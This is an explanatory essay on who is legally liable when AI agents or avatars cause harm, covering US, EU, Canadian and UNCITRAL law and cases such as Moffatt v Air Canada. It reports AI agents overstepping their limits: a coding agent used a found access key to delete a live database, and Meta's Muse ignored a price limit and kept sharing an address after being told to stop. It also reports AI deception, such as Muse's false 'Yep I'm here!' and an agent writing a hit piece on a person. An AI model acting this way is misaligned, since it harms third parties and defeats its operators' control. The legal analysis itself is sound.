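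According to The Decoder, the operator of MJ Rathbun also apologised and gave a partial explanation. But an anonymous apology carries few consequences for the person making it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. This stopped the agent, but probably also destroyed the best evidence for or against the operator's account. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and operators liable for what the agents do.

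## Who is legally liable for what an avatar does

Shambaugh could not have sued MJ Rathbun over its post, because the law does not treat a computer program as a person. A program has no money and cannot appear in court, so any defamation claim would have to be against a human or a company. In most US states, a private individual suing for defamation must show that the publisher of a false statement was at least negligent. An operator who let an agent write about real people without reading its posts would find it hard to deny negligence. Shambaugh would first have to learn who the operator was, although a court can order a web host to disclose what it knows about the operator's identity.

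### Why an avatar is not an agent in law

Muse is an "agent" in ordinary speech, but the law defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A seller with an avatar is therefore legally closer to the owner of a vending machine than to someone who sends a human assistant.

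Someone who deals with an avatar has one fewer person to sue than someone who deals with a human assistant. A human assistant who falsely claims to have authority to sell a car may have to compensate the buyer personally. If an avatar makes the same claim, the buyer can seek compensation only from whoever operated or supplied it.

However, a company that provides software can itself be an agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that the screening had made Workday an agent of the employers. Under that theory, Workday might be directly liable alongside them.

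A person who loses money or suffers harm because of an avatar can bring several kinds of claim. The examples below involve a letting agency.

| Claim | What the person must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The avatar's promise binds the agency, which broke it | The avatar lets a flat to a family, and the agency refuses to hand over the keys |
| Misrepresentation | A careless or dishonest false statement, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss | The avatar wrongly tells a dog owner that the building allows pets, and she pays for a removal van |
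| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and resulting harm | The agency never tests how the avatar handles reports of gas, and a tenant is injured |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused a kind of harm the law covers | A software fault turns off a boiler's safety control, and a tenant suffers burns |
| Consumer law | A business misled a consumer or treated them unfairly | The avatar advertises free cancellation, and the agency charges for it |

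The first three claims usually lead to the agency and the fourth to the provider. Consumer law can reach either of them.

### How an avatar makes a contract

Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14, two automated systems can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An automated system can also form a contract with a person. According to the official commentary, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

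Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the particular deal. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms were, so not every output of an avatar is binding. The drafters mainly had in mind ordering systems that followed fixed rules. In their commentary, they anticipated programs that act autonomously, but left it to the courts to adapt the definitions.

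Under the Act, a person who mistypes an order while dealing with someone else's automated system can sometimes cancel the order, if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. An operator whose avatar makes the mistake has no matching right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, addressed such mistakes in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising result does not change this. But the counterpart may not rely on the action if two conditions both hold:

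- the person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the counterpart knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it.

In December 2023 a man coaxed the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in California into agreeing to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. Both conditions would hold in that case, because no dealer expects to sell a car for a dollar and every buyer knows it. Muse, by contrast, apparently offered a buyer $100 off despite Robb's minimum price. Robb could not have expected Muse to ignore his limit, but the second condition would fail because the buyer had no way to know about it. If the buyer had accepted the offer, he could have held Robb to the price.

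The model law has no force until a country enacts it, so for now it is mostly a guide to how a sensible court might reason. It is also harder to apply when the counterpart is another avatar, since a program has no knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The majority considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not intended to exploit a mistake, and refused to excuse the exchange for reversing the trades. That approach works when a programmer chose the price rule. If a language model negotiates in its own words, a court might instead have to ask what the operator knew when deploying the avatar.

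### Authority that only appears to exist

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent who had no permission to act can still bind the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. An avatar is not an agent, but a court could reason the same way about an operator who puts one in charge of a shop.

The doctrine helps a counterpart when the operator's limits are secret. If the letting agency announces that tenants can book viewings through its avatar, it cannot get out of a Sunday booking by revealing an internal rule against Sunday appointments. The doctrine helps much less when the only evidence of authority comes from the avatar, because an agent ordinarily cannot create authority merely by claiming it. If an avatar emails a buyer from an unknown address and claims to be selling a house for its owner, the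 buyer should check with the owner.

The doctrine also does not bind someone who did nothing to encourage the belief. For example, the Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch gave nobody reason to think the profile spoke for her.

The meeting described by Friedman and Hasler, where a proxy misses the boss's request and seems to volunteer by staying seated, is a harder case. Suppose the proxy's owner is a freelance consultant who would owe a month's work if she had agreed. (With an employee, the boss could usually assign the task anyway.)

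If the boss knows he is looking at a proxy, he probably has no claim. He should realise that the software may have missed his request and that the consultant did not expect the software to volunteer, so both of UNCITRAL's conditions are met.

If the boss thinks the consultant herself is sitting there, her position is weaker. Courts judge agreement by how someone's conduct would look to a reasonable observer, and a person who stays seated when everyone else stands up looks like a volunteer. Her private instruction that the proxy must never accept tasks does not help, because the boss did not know about it.

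An older rule may still protect her, because someone who makes an offer usually cannot treat the other person's inaction as acceptance. A guest who had fallen asleep in the chair, for example, would not owe a month's work. The result could then depend on what else the proxy did. If its software made it nod automatically while the boss described the task, a court might still find that the proxy had shown agreement.

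Friedman and Hasler suggest that the case is especially tricky in mixed mode, where the owner and the software control the avatar together. If the consultant was talking through the avatar a moment earlier, the boss has good reason to think she heard him. Her best protection is to tell the meeting at the start that staying seated, nodding and other automatic movements do not commit her to anything.

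### The airline that blamed its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought his tickets and flew, but the airline refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

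Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

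The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies answer for whatever their chatbots say. It does not bind other courts, and it rested on negligence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might have had a defence. The reasoning about the website also fits a personal agent less well, because Robb does not run Facebook and could not have tested Muse the way an airline can test its own chatbot.

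### The defence that California removed

California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*), but it does not make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove every part of the claim, and the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

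Suppose a letting agency's avatar tells a tenant that a smell of gas is harmless, and she is later hurt in an explosion. The agency can no longer defend itself by saying that a language model generated the message. It can still try to show that she never read the message, that a neighbour caused the explosion, or that the provider concealed a known fault.

Foreseeability could partly revive the forbidden argument that "the AI did it by itself", because "nobody could have predicted that message" is a similar claim. The two can be separated, though, because liability in negligence generally depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not its exact form. Although the agency could not have predicted the avatar's exact words, it could easily have predicted that an untested avatar might give bad advice about gas.

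### A tool that does what it is told

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had said an AI system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had been following instructions.

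The first point is good law, but the second is too broad. Brinsa describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A programming agent there broke its explicit safety rules by using an access key it had found in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. But people had left the key within the agent's reach, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. Responsibility can therefore come from the access people give an avatar as well as from their instructions.

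Meta's first response to Robb was similar. In both cases, who is liable depends on what counts as an instruction, and "Allow Always" was an instruction that Robb had misunderstood.

The remarks are not a rule, and Ferguson has been cautious about holding providers liable for what their customers do. In 2024 he dissented from the Commission's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. The Commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the government's AI Action Plan had directed the Commission to review its earlier AI investigations and orders.

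Even so, the Commission has become more active. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the Commission has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions and limits. An avatar built to MPAI's draft might not produce such a log, because the draft makes identifying the issuer of a command optional.

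Other parts of US law fit avatars badly. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers only intentional access. An operator whose avatar gets into someone else's computer system may not have intended it to. According to Vogel, Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

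Yet the same Act can stop an avatar that does what its user wants. PYMNTS reports that Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against it because Amazon had not agreed to the access. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a user's permission will not be enough to let an avatar act on a platform that objects.

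Congress has not settled who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. Forkast reports that, as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go beyond what anyone told them to do. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, has also called for enforcing existing laws against AI companies (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026). Relying on lawsuits disadvantages people like Usman, whose losses are too small to be worth suing over.

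### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to claim against providers. It treats software as a product and the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market from about that date. An avatar released in September would fall under the older rules, at least until the provider changed it substantially.

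Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their harm. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, such as when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

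The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

This list omits most of the harm an avatar does by talking. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, exclude claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. If an avatar disclosed a woman's address and her former husband attacked her, she could claim for her injuries under the directive, but she could not use it to recover moving costs if she had moved in time to avoid him.

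Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent merge duplicate customer records. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and one customer's history disappears. The directive would not help the company, because it does not cover the loss of data used for work. Hennis also concludes that European law follows Ferguson in making liability depend on control. This is only partly true, since the manufacturer of a defective product is liable regardless of who gave the instruction. An operator becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

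A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims that someone was careless. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in certain cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person who wants to sue an avatar's careless operator must therefore use the national law of one of the 27 EU countries and prove how the software came to do what it did.

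### The keyboard sale under Ontario law

Robb lives in Toronto and the pickup was to take place there, so Ontario law probably governs his sale to Usman. Neither California's statute nor the American rules on electronic contracts would apply.

Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, 2000, a contract can arise between a person and an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a human reviewing each response. Muse's acceptance of $10 for the keyboard could therefore bind Robb. It is fairly safe to infer that it did, because Robb had put the keyboard up for sale and let Muse answer buyers. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says Usman thought he was talking to Robb throughout. Offering $10 for a $15 keyboard is ordinary haggling, so nothing about the price should have made him suspicious. Robb expected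 Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer, but that probably doesn't release him, because courts judge agreement by what the other party could see.

If Robb had refused to sell, Usman's damages would usually be the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the keyboard was worth the $15 Robb asked, that difference is $5. Usman might also claim the cost of a wasted journey, but he would spend far more than the total on bringing the claim.

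To win a claim in Canada for negligent misrepresentation over the false assurance "Yep I'm here!", Usman would have to show that Robb owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue and careless, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he suffered a loss. The statement was untrue, and he relied on it by waiting longer. The other elements are doubtful. *Moffatt* concerned an airline that controlled its own website, but Robb is a private seller, and an Ontario judge might not find him careless for trusting a new product from Meta. In any case, a court would award little, if anything, for eleven lost minutes.

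Muse's later apology, which claimed that Robb had been "tied up", would not count against him. Under Ontario's Apology Act, 2009, an apology made by someone or on their behalf is not an admission of liability.

Robb may have a complaint about the address, most obviously against Meta. Under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand what they were agreeing to and its consequences. Meta found that Muse breached no privacy controls, but that doesn't establish that consent was valid.

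Whether Meta disclosed the address in the legal sense is an open question. The company could argue that Robb disclosed it himself with a tool that Meta supplied. Robb could reply that Meta's software automatically added the address to the message, and that he had no setting to prevent this. His argument seems stronger, but no clear rule settles the question.

Robb also says that Muse kept sharing the address after he told it to stop. Chatbots Behaving Badly and Bot Mutiny both report this, and Bot Mutiny quotes him telling the *Guardian* that Muse "literally gave my address out to five people", the friends he had asked to test it. The claim still rests on his word. If the activity records confirm it, Meta could not rely on his consent for those messages, because he had withdrawn it.

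Even then, he might recover little. He could complain to the federal Privacy Commissioner and then ask the Federal Court for damages. An ordinary negligence claim would probably fail because nobody physically hurt or robbed him, and Canadian courts compensate mental harm only when it is serious and prolonged.

ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' contracts, quotes a clause from Meta's Commercial Terms of March 2024. Under the clause, a user agrees to "indemnify" Meta, or cover its losses, if someone brings a claim against the company related to the user's "services, actions, content or information". If Usman sued Meta over the false assurance, the company might therefore try to recover its losses from Robb.

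Whether it could do so is uncertain, because the terms are for commercial use and one man selling a used keyboard may not qualify. It is also debatable whether a message that Muse invented is one of Robb's "actions". Meta has used plainer wording elsewhere. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that after Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it changed the terms to make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

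Terms like these divide losses between the provider and the user. They cannot take away any claim Usman has, because Usman was not a party to Robb's arrangement with Muse. PYMNTS quotes Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that contracts between companies "do not bind consumers or regulators", and the same reasoning protects anyone else who is not a party to the contract.

Robb has some protection too. Ontario's Consumer Protection Act gives consumers rights that they cannot sign away by contract, including a warranty that services are of reasonably acceptable quality. But Meta could argue that he was not acting as a consumer, since he reviews technology for a living and ran the sale as an experiment. If he paid nothing for Muse, Meta could also argue that the Act requires payment. Meta would have more trouble moving a privacy claim abroad. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada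 refused to enforce a clause that would have sent a British Columbia woman's privacy claim to California.

### Who should pay when nobody was careless

Under Ontario law, the people harmed that evening get no compensation for most of the harm. Lawmakers could change this by making either providers or operators strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

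The argument for making providers liable is that they can usually prevent errors at lower cost than operators can. Suppose that one errand in 10,000 ends with an avatar giving an address to the wrong person, and that this does $3,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is 30 cents per errand. Suppose also that a separate question about the address would prevent the error and take 5 cents' worth of the operator's time per errand. Adding the question would then save a net 25 cents per errand, and a provider that has to pay for the harm has a reason to add it. Operators who had to pay would also benefit from the question, but they cannot redesign the prompt, and few of them know the risk.

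Providers also see errors across millions of conversations and can insure against them. Robb had seen Muse at work for one day.

The argument for holding operators liable is that they decide what an avatar is for and how much it does. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people who are liable only for carelessness have no reason to limit how often they do something risky, as long as they do it carefully. A company that writes to 10,000 strangers will cause some harm even with a well-made avatar and careful review. If the company must pay for that harm, it has a reason to write to fewer people. If the provider must pay, it passes the cost on to all its subscribers, so a landlord who sends three emails a week helps pay for the harm caused by the company's campaign.

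Operators are also easier for the counterpart to find, at least when the avatar discloses whom it represents. Someone who has lost money should know whom to sue without first having to work out whether the prompt, the language model or the instruction was at fault.

These arguments support different rules for businesses and private users. A business that uses an avatar to deal with the public should be strictly liable to the people the avatar harms, much as an employer answers for its staff. It could then recover the money from the provider if the product was defective. A private user like Robb should be liable only for his own carelessness, because a $15 sale should not expose him to large losses from software he cannot inspect. The provider should be strictly liable in his place. This would go further than the European directive, which covers disclosures of private information only if they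 lead to certain kinds of harm.

Open-source software is an awkward exception. The European directive exempts it when it is developed outside any commercial activity, and a volunteer who gives code away can hardly insure against what strangers do with it. For an agent built on something like OpenClaw, strict liability would have to fall on the operator, who may be anonymous or unable to pay. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would help when operators can't pay but would do little about anonymous ones.

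Strict liability could also lead providers to ask for approval constantly. A provider that must pay for mistakes in any action the user didn't approve may want to be able to blame the user who clicked "yes". Users would then read even less of what they approve. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting an approval reduce the provider's share of liability only if the request was clear and gave the user time to refuse.
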